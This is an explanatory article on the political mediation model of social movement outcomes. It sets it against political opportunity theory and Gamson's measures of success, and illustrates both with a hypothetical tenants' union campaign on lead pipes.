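# The political mediation model: when social movements achieve policy change

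## Movements, officials and what counts as policy influence

The political mediation model is a theory in political sociology about when campaigns by ordinary citizens change what governments do. Edwin Amenta, an American sociologist, developed it with several colleagues from the early 1990s. They argue that a movement's effect on policy depends on its political context. Movements make gains mainly where officials, parties or government agencies have both the power and the inclination to respond to pressure. Where either is missing, a movement has to press harder to gain anything.

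The claim is one explanation of why movements of similar size, using similar methods, win at one time and lose at another. Charles Tilly, a historian and sociologist of protest, recounts a French example in the essay collection *How Social Movements Matter* (Giugni, McAdam and Tilly 1999). In 1991 hunger strikes by rejected asylum seekers spread from Bordeaux to Paris and several other cities. The archbishop of Bordeaux gave strikers a room, and about ten thousand people marched in Paris. The government postponed all expulsions for three months and in July issued a decree that met part of the movement's demands. Activists held hunger strikes again that autumn and twice more in 1992, with no significant effect on policy. By the last round the government was confident enough to break up the fasts by force. The movement was already falling apart when the later strikes began, so we cannot tell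 from this case whether its weakness or the government's new confidence made the difference.

How friendly or hostile the political setting is does not explain every difference in outcome either. *The Efficacy Of Protest* compares four campaigns by one non-violent animal-rights group in Seattle, against hunting, circuses, animal experiments and the fur trade. Tactics, organisation and political context were similar in all four, but the results differed, which the study attributes to culture and identity.

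Scholars who think politics matters most disagree about how it works. On the older political opportunity view, a movement's chances depend largely on the political system and the moment, so movements win when institutions are open to them. Amenta and his colleagues reply that no setting or tactic works everywhere, and that a movement gains when its form of pressure suits the officials it faces. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, who studied poor people's movements in the United States, argued that such movements win by disruption and have little else to bargain with. Sceptics give most of the credit to public opinion and elections, which might have produced the same laws without a movement. Some scholars hold that movements create their own allies, in which case friendly officials are one of a movement's achievements rather than a matter of luck.

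### Movements and the officials they face

A social movement, which many sociologists call a challenger, consists of organisations that mobilise ordinary people over time to win something from the state that they lack the routine power to get. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, define political movements in much the same way. They count lobbying, lawsuits and press conferences as movement activity alongside marches and civil disobedience, and they include established bodies such as the National Organization for Women. They exclude the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Medical Association, whose members do not lack power. They also exclude public opinion, because it may influence policy by itself, and including it in the definition would make it impossible to compare its influence with that of movements.

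Amenta and Young (1999), in *Democratic States and Social Movements*, contrast challengers with "members of the polity", the groups with routine power, for whom everyday politics already works. Members usually need only to defend what they have, while challengers typically need a new law, programme or agency, and so need officials to do something they would not otherwise do.

Writers on movements tend to call any helpful official an ally, though these officials behave very differently. Suppose a tenants' union wants its state to make landlords replace lead water pipes. A sympathetic official would support the measure if it came to a decision. Senator Ames, for example, would vote for the bill but does nothing to bring it to the floor. A champion spends their own time, standing or agenda power to advance the measure. Senator Boyd drafts the bill, calls in favours to find co-sponsors and drops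 his own roads bill to make time for it. A pivotal official is one whose consent the measure needs, whether or not they care about the issue. Senator Cole is pivotal because she chairs the housing committee and decides whether the bill gets a vote. Chamber leaders, legislators with deciding votes and executives with a veto can also be pivotal. If Cole never brings the bill to a vote, it fails despite support from Ames and Boyd. If she takes it up as her own cause, she is both a champion and a pivotal official, and the union's task becomes much easier.

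The number of officials who can block a policy depends on the constitution. In the United States, the president and Congress can block each other, and the courts can block both. Congress also divides itself into committees with their own jurisdictions, and each state repeats most of this arrangement. Amenta and Young argue that having so many veto points works against challengers, who usually want something new. But it helps anyone trying to prevent a new policy, including a movement, because a blocking campaign may need to win over only one pivotal official.

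### Success, and why researchers stopped measuring it

Sociologist William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) set the terms for research on movement outcomes. It followed 53 American challenging groups active between 1800 and 1945 and applied two tests to each. A group won "new advantages" if its programme was mainly in force within fifteen years of the end of its challenge. It won "acceptance" if its opponents or the authorities came to treat it as a legitimate voice for the people it claimed to represent. Combining the two tests gives four possible outcomes.

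| | New advantages | Few or no new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Full response | Co-optation |
| No acceptance | Pre-emption | Collapse |

The scheme captures real differences. Ruud Koopmans and Paul Statham, in the collection by Giugni and colleagues, apply Gamson's terms to the German extreme right of the early 1990s. After waves of violence against foreigners, the main parties agreed in December 1992 to restrict the constitutional right to asylum. The authorities also banned the most important extreme-right organisations outside parliament, and the extreme-right parties took only 1.9% of the vote in the 1994 national election. The movement had gained a policy change but no standing, which Gamson calls pre-emption.

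Gamson's test of new advantages judges a group against its own demands, so a group that demands a great deal can fail even if the fraction it wins changes millions of lives. This may have happened with the Townsend Plan, a pension scheme of the 1930s that Congress never enacted, although Congress did create Social Security. Radical movements in Western democracies always fall short of their stated goals, so nearly all of them fail the test by definition. A group that asks for little and gets it counts as a success. A group's programme can also contain items that would do nothing for the people it speaks for. Gamson himself doubted that several proposals of Charles Coughlin's National Union for Social Justice, a movement of the 1930s, would have helped its poor and unemployed supporters.

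Marco Giugni, who introduces the collection, adds that factions within a movement often disagree about its goals, so they may also disagree about whether an outcome is a victory or a sell-out. The measure also can't distinguish harm from failure, because its lowest point is "no gains", even though protest can lead to repression or to a law that takes rights away.

Acceptance has a different weakness. When a government invites a movement's leaders to its meetings, the leaders benefit, but the wider group may not. Piven and Cloward argued that such access can weaken a movement by drawing its organisers away from protest. When the sociologist Charles Ragin reanalysed Gamson's data, he treated acceptance as a possible cause of new advantages, not as a success in itself.

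In their chapter for Giugni and colleagues, Edwin Amenta and Michael Young proposed judging movements instead by the collective benefits they produce. A collective benefit goes to a whole group, whether or not its members took part in the movement or the state adopted the movement's own programme. A pension for everyone over 65 is a collective benefit because people receive it even if they never went to a meeting. A seat on an advisory board for the movement's president counts only if it leads to a gain for the wider group. Under this standard, harm counts as a negative benefit, and a movement can have a large influence even if it fails to achieve its own goals.

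Benefits also differ in how long they last. American veterans' organisations won early payment, in 1936 instead of 1945, of a bonus for those who had served in the First World War, but veterans of later wars got nothing from it. A law that entitles a category of people to regular payments keeps providing them until it is repealed. The right to vote is more valuable still, because it makes all of the group's later political action more effective. Amenta and Young rank benefits on this scale and place most of what movements seek from the state in the middle.

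The collective-benefit standard demands more judgement than Gamson's did, because the researcher has to decide which group a movement represents and what is good for that group. With animal-rights campaigns, for example, it is unclear whether the beneficiaries are the animals or the people who care about them. Amenta and Young advise starting with the parts of the movement's own programme that would actually help the group, then looking for helpful measures that the programme left out. Critics could object that this lets a scholar credit a movement with things it never asked for. The objection is reasonable, and it makes the separate question of cause, taken up below, more important. *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* cites seven rival typologies of outcomes, so the field has not settled on one scheme. But for laws and public spending, the collective-benefit standard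 has largely replaced the idea of success.

### Four stages of policy

Policy passes through stages, and a movement can affect one without affecting the next. Amenta and colleagues distinguish four: an issue reaches the agenda, officials settle the content of a bill, the legislature passes it, and agencies or courts implement it. A movement that gets its issue onto the agenda raises the chance that its group will gain something, though the gain is not yet defined. Changing the bill's content alters how much the group would gain. The legislature's vote determines whether the group gains that amount or nothing, and implementation determines how much of the promised benefit people receive.

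A movement can greatly raise a bill's chance of clearing one stage while the bill remains unlikely to pass. Suppose the lead-pipe bill has a 10% chance of getting a committee vote and, if it gets one, a 5% chance of becoming law, which makes its overall chance 0.5%. If marches organised by the tenants' union raise the chance of a committee vote to 60% and change nothing afterwards, the bill is six times as likely to become law, but its overall chance is still only 3%.

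Amenta and colleagues conclude from research in the 2000s that protest has the most influence on the agenda. Susan Olzak and Sarah Soule, for example, found that environmental protest in the United States affected how many hearings Congress held, and hearings tend to go with later action. There is less evidence that protest changes the final vote, partly because different people decide at different stages. A committee chair can hold a hearing fairly easily, while a vote puts members on record and draws opponents who had no reason to contest the hearing.

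What attracts supporters to a movement can repel the people whose votes it needs later. Rory McVeigh and his co-authors found that the stark division between "us" and "them" that helped the Ku Klux Klan recruit members reduced its influence on elections. An organisation that is good at mobilising crowds may also be poor at drafting legislation or briefing senators. Implementation requires a different kind of work again, because protests have usually ended by the time an agency writes its rules. Kenneth Andrews found that the civil rights movement in the American South made gains in implementation where it had diverse leaders, several organisations and money from its own members, all of which remain after a march is over.

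### Showing that a movement made the difference

A benefit that follows a campaign may not have resulted from it. To establish influence, a researcher has to show that the benefit would have been smaller, come later or not come at all if the movement had not existed or had acted differently. Amenta and Young complain that scholars often skip this step with a phrase such as "soon after the protests, Congress responded". They make the same criticism of Gamson, who counted a programme as won if it came into force in time, regardless of who had brought that about.

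A movement's influence on policy is hard to isolate because public opinion, elections and events tend to change along with protest. An economic slump drives angry citizens into movements and frightens governments into spending. A new governing party may encourage protest and pass the laws the protesters want for reasons of its own. Kolb's *Protest and Opportunity* lists interest groups, public opinion, the mass media and political parties among the forces that affect the same outcomes as movements. In Germany, Koopmans found that rises in extreme-right violence came before sharper debate and then stricter asylum rules. But the right wing of the Christian Democrats had demanded the change before the violence peaked, and the timing alone cannot show whether they would have got it anyway.

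Dates can at least rule out some claims of influence. President Kennedy sent his civil rights bill to Congress on 19 June 1963, before the March on Washington on 28 August, so the march cannot have put that bill on the agenda. It may have affected the bill's content or passage, and earlier protests, such as those in Birmingham, may have affected Kennedy's decision to send it.

Historians look for proof in documents that show officials changing course. Amenta and colleagues ask for evidence that the movement altered leaders' plans, the content of a proposal, the votes of pivotal legislators, or the speed and manner of implementation. That requires knowing what those officials intended before the movement appeared. Statisticians compare many states, cities or years and check whether movement activity is still associated with policy after controlling for other influences. Where there are too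 few cases for that, a researcher can compare a place where the movement was strong with a similar place where it was weak. Tilly recommended starting from outcomes and looking for the supposed cause, then starting from cases where the cause was present and checking whether the outcome followed. Working only from outcomes tends to produce studies made up mostly of successful campaigns, and Giugni urges scholars to include those that won nothing.

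Researchers have often found evidence that movements influenced particular laws. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles, published in five leading journals between 2001 and 2009, which examined 54 movements or movement organisations. All but four found at least one positive relationship between the movement and a political outcome, and in 45 of the 54 that relationship held up against other explanations. These results probably overstate the influence of movements in general, because 31 of the 54 examinations concerned five of the most prominent American movements, and large movements did better than small ones. Only 3 of 24 analyses of labour, black civil rights and feminism found weak or no influence, while 13 of 30 analyses of other movements found weak, no or negative influence. Journals may also be more likely to publish studies that find an effect.

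A movement's effect on policy can be direct, indirect or joint. In a direct effect, the movement changes policy by itself. For example, the tenants' union blockades the housing department until Cole gives way, and she would have done so whoever else was in office and whatever the voters thought. In an indirect effect, the movement first changes something else that influences policy. The union persuades the public that lead pipes are dangerous, or helps elect Boyd, which then leads to a change in the law. In a joint effect, the movement matters only, or much more, in combination with something it did not create. The union's marches achieve nothing while Cole chairs the committee. Then an election the union had no part in replaces her with a chair looking for a popular cause, and similar marches get the bill passed.

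Statisticians use "mediation" for indirect effects, where one thing acts through another. When Amenta and colleagues report that 47 of the 50 positive effects in their review were mediated, they mostly mean joint effects, in which the size of a movement's influence varied with something else. The most common such factor was the party in power, in 18 cases. The total is high, but Amenta is the model's principal author, and all but five of the 54 examinations had looked for such a pattern. Joint effects are also easy to miss. A researcher who averaged the effect of the tenants' marches across both chairs might conclude that marching barely mattered, although the new chair would have had no popular cause to take up without it.

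## The earlier theory: political opportunity

From the 1970s, well before Amenta and his colleagues developed the mediation model, several American sociologists and political scientists argued that movements rise, and win, when the political system opens to them. They used the term "political opportunity structure" for the features of a political system and moment that make it easier or harder for a movement to mobilise or win. Somma (2023), in *Resource Mobilization and Political Process Theories in Latin America*, ranks the resulting approach, usually called political process theory, among the most influential in the study of movements.

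The theory starts from the fact that grievances usually last much longer than movements do. Black southerners had lived under segregation for decades before the mass protests of the 1950s and 1960s, so injustice alone cannot explain why the protests came when they did. The political scientist Sidney Tarrow argued in 1994, in one of the main statements of the theory, that people join movements when they see a better chance of success. A group with mild complaints and little money may mobilise when officials look vulnerable, while a group with deep grievances and strong organisations may stay quiet if nothing suggests that action will work. Tarrow added that movements, once under way, create further opportunities themselves. The theory would also explain why the French hunger strikes stopped working once the government had grown confident.

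### Protest in partly open cities

*The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities* (Eisinger 1972) was the first study to use the idea systematically. It described a city's opportunity structure as the "openings, weak spots, barriers, and resources" of its political system, and compared two hypotheses about protest. One was that protest comes from frustration, and so should be most common where government shuts people out. The other was that it comes from impatience, and so should be most common where government has begun to open up, because people there can see that pressure might work while most of their problems remain. Under the second hypothesis, protest would be rare both in the most closed cities, where officials suppress it, and in the most responsive ones, where nobody needs it.

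To test this, Eisinger and his assistants read local newspapers published from May to October 1968 for 43 cities of 100,000 to one million people. They counted 120 protests against city councils, schools, police departments and other local bodies. They left out riots, campus protests and antiwar demonstrations, so later writers who cite the study to explain the 1960s riots are mistaken.

Protest was more common in cities with an elected mayor than in cities where the council hired a professional manager. Eleven of the 17 mayoral cities had three or more protests, compared with eight of the 26 manager cities. Black protest was also more common where black residents' share of council seats was closer to their share of the population. Both conditions are signs of an open system. But protest was also more common where few people worked as managers, proprietors or officials, which Eisinger took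 to mean that a small group held most of the skills and status that power requires. The cities with the most protests had an elected mayor but filled council seats by city-wide vote, which makes it harder for a minority living in a few neighbourhoods to elect anyone. He concluded that protest was most frequent in partly open cities.

The relationships between openness and protest were modest. Three features of city government (mayor or manager, how voters chose the council, and whether parties contested elections) together accounted for 17% of the variation in protest, and a city's population predicted protest better than any single measure of openness. Eisinger had data for only one summer, so he could not observe any city becoming more open. His preferred hypothesis was also hard to refute, because a positive link between protest and one kind of openness supported it, and so did a negative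 link with another kind.

Eisinger also found that officials met or spoke with protesters in 58% of cases but made concessions in only 15%. In another 24% officials put off a decision, so some gains may have come later. He concluded that protest worked mainly as a way of gaining access to officials. The conditions that encourage protest in a partly open city may therefore not help protesters win concessions.

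### The political process model

Charles Tilly broadened the theory in *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978) by treating threats as equal in importance to opportunities. People may act because they see a chance to gain something or because they are about to lose something they have. Most scholars who followed him focused on opportunity and neglected threat.

The sociologist Doug McAdam turned these ideas into a general model in his 1982 book on the civil rights movement. He traced the movement's opportunities to changes it had not caused. The cotton economy collapsed, and black southerners moved to places where they could vote. Their votes shifted to the Democratic Party, and America's new role as a world power made racial injustice at home more awkward. Lynchings became rarer, which made organising less dangerous.

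In McAdam's model, an opening like this is only one of three ingredients. A group also needs organisations through which to act, as black southerners had in their churches, and its members must share a belief that their situation is unjust and that acting together could change it. McAdam (1999), in *Revisiting the U.S. Civil Rights Movement*, still thought this a useful starting point but criticised how mechanically scholars had come to apply it. An opening leads to protest only if people notice it and see it as a chance to act. Similarly, the existence of a network of churches does not explain how ministers and congregations came to see a church as a place from which to organise protest.

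Writers have proposed many lists of the dimensions of political opportunity. McAdam's 1996 list has four, which he thought most scholars could accept. The measures below come from McAdam, Eisinger, and a statistical study of the civil rights movement in Meyer and Minkoff's *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity* (2004).

| Dimension | Examples of measures |
|---|---|
| Openness of political institutions | An elected mayor; black residents' share of council seats relative to their share of the population (Eisinger) |
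| Instability of elite alignments | Change in the number of Democrats in Congress; number of congressional races with a margin of 4% or less (Meyer and Minkoff) |
| Presence of elite allies | A Democratic president (Meyer and Minkoff) |
| The state's capacity and willingness to repress | Decline in lynchings (McAdam) |

Some of these are loose proxies. A Democratic president in the 1950s or 1960s was a more likely ally for civil rights groups than a Republican one, but party alone doesn't show whether he would make any effort to help them. Private mobs committed most lynchings, so a fall in their number is as much evidence about white southerners as about the state.

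### Four countries and their nuclear programmes

Comparing countries lets researchers study movements with roughly the same cause under different political systems. The best-known comparison is Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), a study of movements against nuclear power in four democracies. Kitschelt distinguished between how open a state was to demands from outside government and how capable it was of carrying out its policies.

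| | Open to outside demands | Closed to outside demands |
|---|---|---|
| Strong capacity to carry out policy | Sweden | France |
| Weak capacity to carry out policy | United States | West Germany |

Kitschelt expected movements in open systems to work mainly through official channels such as lobbying, lawsuits and elections, and movements in closed systems to turn more to confrontation. A government with a strong capacity to carry out policy could change course if its opponents persuaded it, and press ahead if they did not. Where capacity was weak, he expected stalemate, since neither the government nor its critics could push a programme through.

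Sweden and France broadly fit this theory. According to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, Swedish opponents worked within ordinary politics and delayed the expansion of nuclear power. Protest in France was just as widespread, but the French government built one of the largest nuclear programmes in the world. *Peoples' movements and protests*, an activist history and a weaker source, explains the French defeat differently. In its account, the organisers of a mass demonstration at Malville let each participant decide whether to use violence. The local community refused to support the march, the police easily put it down, and the movement never rebuilt trust. If that account is right, different tactics might have worked better against the same closed state.

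West Germany is harder to classify. Opponents of nuclear power there delayed the programme through the courts, waste-disposal rules and the division of power between federal and state governments. Using Kitschelt's scheme, a scholar can treat these delays as a sign of weak capacity, but could as easily call the courts and state governments openings. The United States raises a similar problem. Kitschelt classed it as open because movements there have many points of access, but Amenta and Young see these as veto points that hinder most movements. Anti-nuclear groups wanted to stop something, so courts and divided powers helped them.

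Later studies of nuclear power found that the opportunity structure explained less than Kitschelt's table suggests. Rucht, in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, compared the United States, France and West Germany and judged the concept too simple to explain movements' strategies. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, studied 18 wealthy countries before the Chernobyl accident and found that political institutions mattered, along with public opinion, conflict among elites and how achievable the movement's goals were. Which opportunities mattered depended on the movement's demands.

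### How far the concept stretches

In *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, the sociologists Goodwin and Jasper (1999) sharply criticize the theory, arguing that its defenders face a dilemma. If "political opportunity" means anything that helps people act together, movements need it by definition, because a movement is people acting together. If it means a short list of political conditions, it leaves many movements unexplained. Goodwin and Jasper point out that other contributors to the book in which McAdam published his four dimensions added their own factors to explain the movements they studied. One scholar of the American movement against US intervention in Central America counted President Reagan's preoccupation with the region as an opportunity, although his policy there was what the movement was protesting.

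A narrow definition of political opportunity does not fit some cases. The American gay rights movement took off after the Stonewall riot of June 1969, a few months after Richard Nixon's inauguration had ended eight years of Democratic presidents. McAdam conceded that opportunities seemed to be shrinking at the time. He also doubted that political openings explain most movements inspired by an earlier one. Goodwin and Jasper reply that if most movements are inspired by earlier ones, the theory does not explain most movements.

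Even the standard dimensions of political opportunity can help or hurt a movement. A powerful ally may bring money and access but reduce the movement's independence. Elections may open debate on an issue or shift attention to the candidates' personalities. Repression usually deters protest, but in parts of Central America indiscriminate state violence at first drove more people into opposition. Goodwin and Jasper also object to treating repression as a fixed feature of a state. Although the US government is far better equipped to crush a strike than it was a century ago, it is much less likely to send in troops.

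In *Regress and Progress in the Study of Contentious Politics*, Tarrow accused the pair of attacking a caricature. He has a point, since many scholars used political opportunity as a guide to what to look for and never claimed it was a universal law. Researchers can also avoid much of the criticism by choosing their measures before they see the results. The criticism that the concept is stretched too far applies most strongly to histories of a single successful movement, where almost anything that preceded the victory can look like an opening.

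### Conditions for mobilising and conditions for winning

Early scholars of movement outcomes assumed that whatever helps a movement mobilise also helps it win. Amenta and colleagues report that later work supports only part of this assumption. A movement does seem to need a large following to have influence, but what attracts followers can also reduce its influence, as it did for the Ku Klux Klan.

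A hostile government can also draw more people into a movement while making policy change less likely. David Meyer found that American campaigners against nuclear weapons reached the widest public when government policy looked most belligerent and official routes to influence were closed, which was also when they were least likely to get the policies they wanted. Meyer and Debra Minkoff note a similar pattern among environmentalists and on both sides of the abortion debate. In such periods, the size of the crowds is a poor guide to a law's prospects. Tilly's account had included this response to threat, but the later theory had neglected it.

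Meyer and Minkoff tested the difference between mobilising and winning with yearly figures on the American civil rights movement from 1955 to 1985. Their three outcomes were the number of protests, the number of new civil rights organisations, and spending by the US Commission on Civil Rights, a federal body. They compared two sets of models of how opportunity works. In one, real changes in rules and power help activists who are always trying. In the other, activists watch for visible signals, such as a favourable mention of civil rights in the president's annual address to Congress.

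Protest peaked from 1961 to 1965, but the Commission's budget grew substantially from 1970 to 1978, as protest declined. Few conditions had the same effect on protest, new organisations and the budget. Protest raised the budget but was associated with fewer new organisations in the model based on signals. A larger budget reduced protest, as did the election of black members to Congress. Each additional member was associated with about 15% less protest, perhaps because conventional politics had become more attractive. None of the signals predicted the Commission's spending. Only a Democratic president was associated with increases in all three outcomes, in the models based on rules and power.

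These results come from 31 yearly observations, and several are only marginally significant. One commission's budget is also a narrow measure of policy. The study treats the major laws of the mid-1960s as a change in the movement's opportunities, so it does not explain how those laws passed. It does show that a researcher who used protest as a stand-in for policy success would have drawn the wrong conclusions about several conditions.

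Their models also estimate separate effects for protest and for a Democratic president, so they would miss a joint effect. A friendly president might have raised the budget without any marches, so a favourable context does not establish what the movement contributed. Amenta and his colleagues designed the mediation model to answer that question.

Political opportunity theory also doesn't identify which tactics a movement should use. In the cities Eisinger studied, a picket outside city hall could lose an elected mayor votes. A hired manager answers to the council, so protesters in a city with a manager might have done better to lobby a few councillors. Kitschelt went further than most by linking the political system to tactics, but he mainly predicted which tactics movements would adopt. A movement may adopt the usual tactic for its country even when another would work better on the officials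 it needs to influence.

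## The political mediation model and what it claims

The political mediation model focuses on how well a movement's tactics suit the officials it needs to influence. Amenta, Bruce Carruthers and Yvonne Zylan used the name in the title of a 1992 article on the Townsend Plan, the pension movement of the 1930s. In *The Strategies and Contexts of Social Protest*, Amenta, Halfmann and Young (1999) stated the central claim that organising people and holding limited protests brings collective benefits in favourable political circumstances, while less favourable ones call for more assertive action. Amenta, Caren and Olasky (2005), in *Age for Leisure?*, added that a tactic's effectiveness also depends on the kind of influence a movement wants. Amenta's book *When Movements Matter* (2006) sets out the theory at length. All four works study the American pension movement of the 1930s and 1940s, so the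 model was developed largely from one case.

### From pressure to a changed decision

A movement can recruit members and raise money on its own, but it cannot pass a law. Amenta and colleagues contrast this with people pooling money for a pizza, who get the pizza as soon as they have collected the money. A movement with members and money still depends on presidents, legislators, administrators or judges, who all face other pressures.

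In the model, pressure works in three steps. A large number of committed people press a plausible claim. An official sees that the movement could help or hurt a goal the official already has. The official then changes course, perhaps by sponsoring a bill, scheduling a vote or enforcing a rule.

Officials want different things depending on their job. An elected politician may want to win the next election, hold a coalition together or rise in the polls, while the head of an agency may want public support for its mission. In the lead-pipe example, the tenants' union can appeal to both kinds of official without having to change their minds about lead pipes. Senator Cole may have no interest in plumbing, but if she faces a close race, the union can offer her a popular cause. The director of the state housing department may have asked for more inspectors for years, and the union can fill the budget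 hearing with people who want them too.

Politicians also act on party principles and personal values, so the model gives great weight to who holds office. A movement that wants a new benefit typically needs like-minded officials to do what it can't, such as draft the bill and gather votes for it. The same rally therefore has more effect when officials already sympathize with the movement.

### How much pressure each context calls for

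A context is favourable when the governing party or coalition is inclined to help and any agency that handles the issue is willing and able to help.

| Political context | What the movement needs to do | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Government and agency both supportive | Mobilise people and hold limited or symbolic protests | Gains are likely |
| Either the government or the agency not supportive | Take more assertive action, such as campaigning against opponents at elections | Gains are possible but harder to win |
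| Neither supportive | Take assertive action over a long period, or wait for a change of government | Few gains |
| State denies the group democratic rights | Win those rights, or find support among people who have them | Almost no influence on policy |

When both are supportive, officials already want to act, and a modest protest assures them that people will welcome it.

When a movement lacks either a friendly government or a capable, friendly agency, it has to make up for what is missing. A friendly legislature without a capable agency can pass a law that nobody enforces. A friendly agency under an indifferent government can still help, since regulators sometimes extend their mandates without new legislation, as in Amenta and colleagues' example of state labour commissions. But the agency depends on the government for its budget, and the movement may have to protect it by making cuts politically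 risky.

The model's reasoning implies that a movement will struggle to influence policy when no leader or agency is ready to turn a concession into a working programme. A legislator who fears the movement can contribute only one vote. Influence is even harder for a group without democratic rights, because its members cannot threaten anyone at the polls.

The table implies that comparing tactics by their success rates can be misleading. If movements use their most forceful tactics mainly where officials are hostile, those tactics will often fail even if they work better than the alternatives. Researchers who ignored this context could conclude that assertive action is useless or even harmful.

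Movements struggle to influence policy on some issues in almost any context. Amenta and colleagues list military policy, policies that touch the main divisions in a country's politics, policies with a lot of money or power at stake, and policies on which public opinion is very strong. On such issues, a movement is more likely to face powerful opponents inside and outside government.

### Why an election threat can outweigh a sit-in

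Many scholars divide tactics into disruptive ones, such as occupations, and "assimilative" ones, which work through ordinary politics, and tend to assume that disruption is stronger. The mediation model instead compares tactics by their assertiveness, meaning how strongly they threaten or promise something that officials value. Politicians usually value their office most, and Amenta and colleagues argue that they fear a movement that could end their careers much more than one that might occupy their offices.

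If the tenants' union holds a sit-in at Senator Cole's office, she has an awkward few days, the police clear the room, and the story is probably over before the next election. But suppose she won her seat by 3,000 votes, and 2,000 of her voters belong to the union. If they all switch to her opponent and nothing else changes, she loses by 1,000. The union can make that threat without breaking any rule, by sending her a polite letter and a list of names.

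If Cole had won by 30,000 votes, the letter would not worry her, and the sit-in might embarrass her more. Electoral threats have little effect on judges or career administrators who never face voters. The threat also has to be believable, so the movement needs members who would vote on this issue. Unions and other movements can also offer rewards, such as canvassers for a candidate who supports them.

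Protest usually aims at a quick response, while electoral work builds influence that a movement can use again when the official next faces the voters. The effects of this slower pressure are harder to trace, and there is much less research on them. Amenta and colleagues acknowledge that scholars have often claimed electoral action is influential but have rarely shown it. One study they cite found that support for the Christian Right, an American religious conservative movement, explained state election results less well than the openness of the parties' nomination processes to the movement did. The argument about what politicians fear is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for the effect of protest on the agenda.

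### Five conditions for major national change

The model is most demanding for American movements that want far-reaching national change. Amenta and colleagues think such a movement is likely to need five things at once: a favourable partisan context, an issue already on the agenda, strong organisation and mobilisation, credible claims aimed at both elites and the public, and plausible assertive action. They expect campaigns for voting rights or civil rights to need the same things.

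Suppose tenants' unions in forty states form a national federation, which asks Congress to make landlords replace every lead pipe, with the federal government paying half the cost. The partisan context is favourable because one party holds the presidency and both chambers, and renters are an important part of its vote. The issue is on the agenda because tests found lead in the water of several large cities, and two committees have held hearings.

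The federation has 900,000 members, with branches in most congressional districts. Its geographical spread matters as much as its size. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argues that mass organisations need a wide geographical presence to influence Congress because its members represent districts. Newer advocacy groups with a Washington office and mostly nominal members often lack this presence.

The federation's claims are credible to the public, which has seen the test results, and to officials, who have a costed plan for the work. David Cress and David Snow argue that a movement has to identify a problem and offer a believable solution. Holly McCammon found something similar in campaigns to let women serve on juries in American states. The winning campaigns presented the problem as serious and widespread, gave a clear rationale and offered concrete evidence for their proposal. Few studies of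 such arguments have tested their effect against other possible causes.

Finally, the federation takes assertive action by publishing how each member of Congress voted, canvassing for supporters in close races and promising to campaign against 25 opponents.

Under the model, the five conditions depend on one another, so losing one can make the other four ineffective. If the other party takes the Senate, its leaders can keep the bill from a vote. Without the hearings, members of Congress would have no bill to vote on, so the federation could not tell its friends from its opponents. If all 900,000 federation members lived in ten cities, most of Congress could ignore them. If the plan had no cost estimate, opponents could agree that lead is dangerous and still vote the plan down as unworkable. Without an electoral threat, members of Congress who like the bill could quietly give in to the landlords.

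The research suggests that the federation would need only a few of these conditions if its goal were to get an issue onto the agenda or enlarge an existing programme. For major change, Marco Giugni adds that public opinion must also be on the movement's side.

Even if all five conditions are present and the bill passes, the federation may not have been necessary. A scandal over poisoned water and a president looking for a popular cause might have produced the same law without it. If other forces can substitute for mobilisation, movements will rarely matter much, even if they are often involved when policy changes.

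### What "mediation" means here

Most of the effects proposed in the political mediation model are joint effects, which statisticians call moderation or interaction. The model's name misleads readers who know "mediation" as the statistical term for indirect effects.

These invented figures give the chance that the lead-pipe bill becomes law.

| | Unsupportive government | Supportive government |
|---|---|---|
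| No campaign | 1% | 10% |
| Campaign | 3% | 40% |

The campaign adds 2 percentage points under an unsupportive government and 30 under a supportive one. If *M* is 1 when there is a campaign and 0 otherwise, and *C* is 1 when the government is supportive and 0 otherwise, the table amounts to:

chance of passage (%) = 1 + 2*M* + 9*C* + 28*MC*

The last term, the interaction, applies only when both the campaign and the supportive government are present, and it accounts for most of the 40%. The mediation model predicts that this term is large. It would be zero if protest and friendly officials each helped separately.

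Suppose instead that the campaign works only by helping to elect a supportive government. It raises the chance of electing one from 20% to 50%, and a supportive government raises the bill's chance of passing from 1% to 10%. The campaign therefore raises the bill's chance by 30% of 9 percentage points, or 2.7 points. This is mediation in the statistical sense. A researcher looking for it would measure the campaign's effect on elections, while one looking for an interaction would compare similar campaigns under different governments.

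The name is partly justified, because the model also includes a chain in which protest changes what an official expects to gain or lose, and this changes policy. But the change in the official's expectations is hard to observe, and researchers usually test the claim that the same pressure has different effects in different contexts. For this reason, Amenta and Elliott (2017), in *All the Right Movements?*, call it a "joint effects" model. A movement can also produce both patterns, by helping to elect a supportive government and then protesting while it is in office.

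Amenta and Elliott add that movements may gain influence in more than one way. They adapted the model to explain which American movements received extensive newspaper coverage in the twentieth century. They proposed four conditions, two of them features of the movement (a capacity for disruption and a large number of organisations) and two of its political context (one party in control of government and an existing policy that benefits the movement's group). They predicted that any three would be enough for extensive coverage, so a movement with few organisations could still receive it if the other three conditions held.

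To test this, they used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), a method that finds which combinations of conditions occur with an outcome across a moderate number of cases. The results broadly supported the model, showing four routes to extensive coverage, each combining features of the movement and its context. But newspapers' reasons for covering a movement differ from legislators' reasons for acting, so the finding supports the claim about policy only indirectly.

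### Judging the context before the outcome

Critics can object that the model is circular if scholars judge whether a context was favourable by whether the movement won. For example, a scholar might infer that a president was disposed to help because he signed a pension law, or that the context was hostile because he vetoed it. The model would then fit every outcome without explaining any of them. The same problem arises if scholars judge how assertive a tactic was by whether officials gave in.

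As with political opportunity, the remedy is to choose the measures before looking at the result. Amenta, Halfmann and Young refer to "specified" favourable and less favourable circumstances, so their claim is about conditions that a researcher can check in advance. These include which party held the legislature and the executive, how its members had voted on similar bills, and whether an agency had the staff and legal authority to act. A researcher can also measure the force of an electoral campaign by comparing the number of votes a movement could shift with the margins in the seats it targeted.

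If researchers follow these rules, the evidence can count against the model, and sometimes it has. Two articles in the review by Amenta and colleagues, one by Soule and Olzak and the other by Giugni, looked for joint effects and found no significant ones. Most of the others found them, and a later section weighs that evidence.

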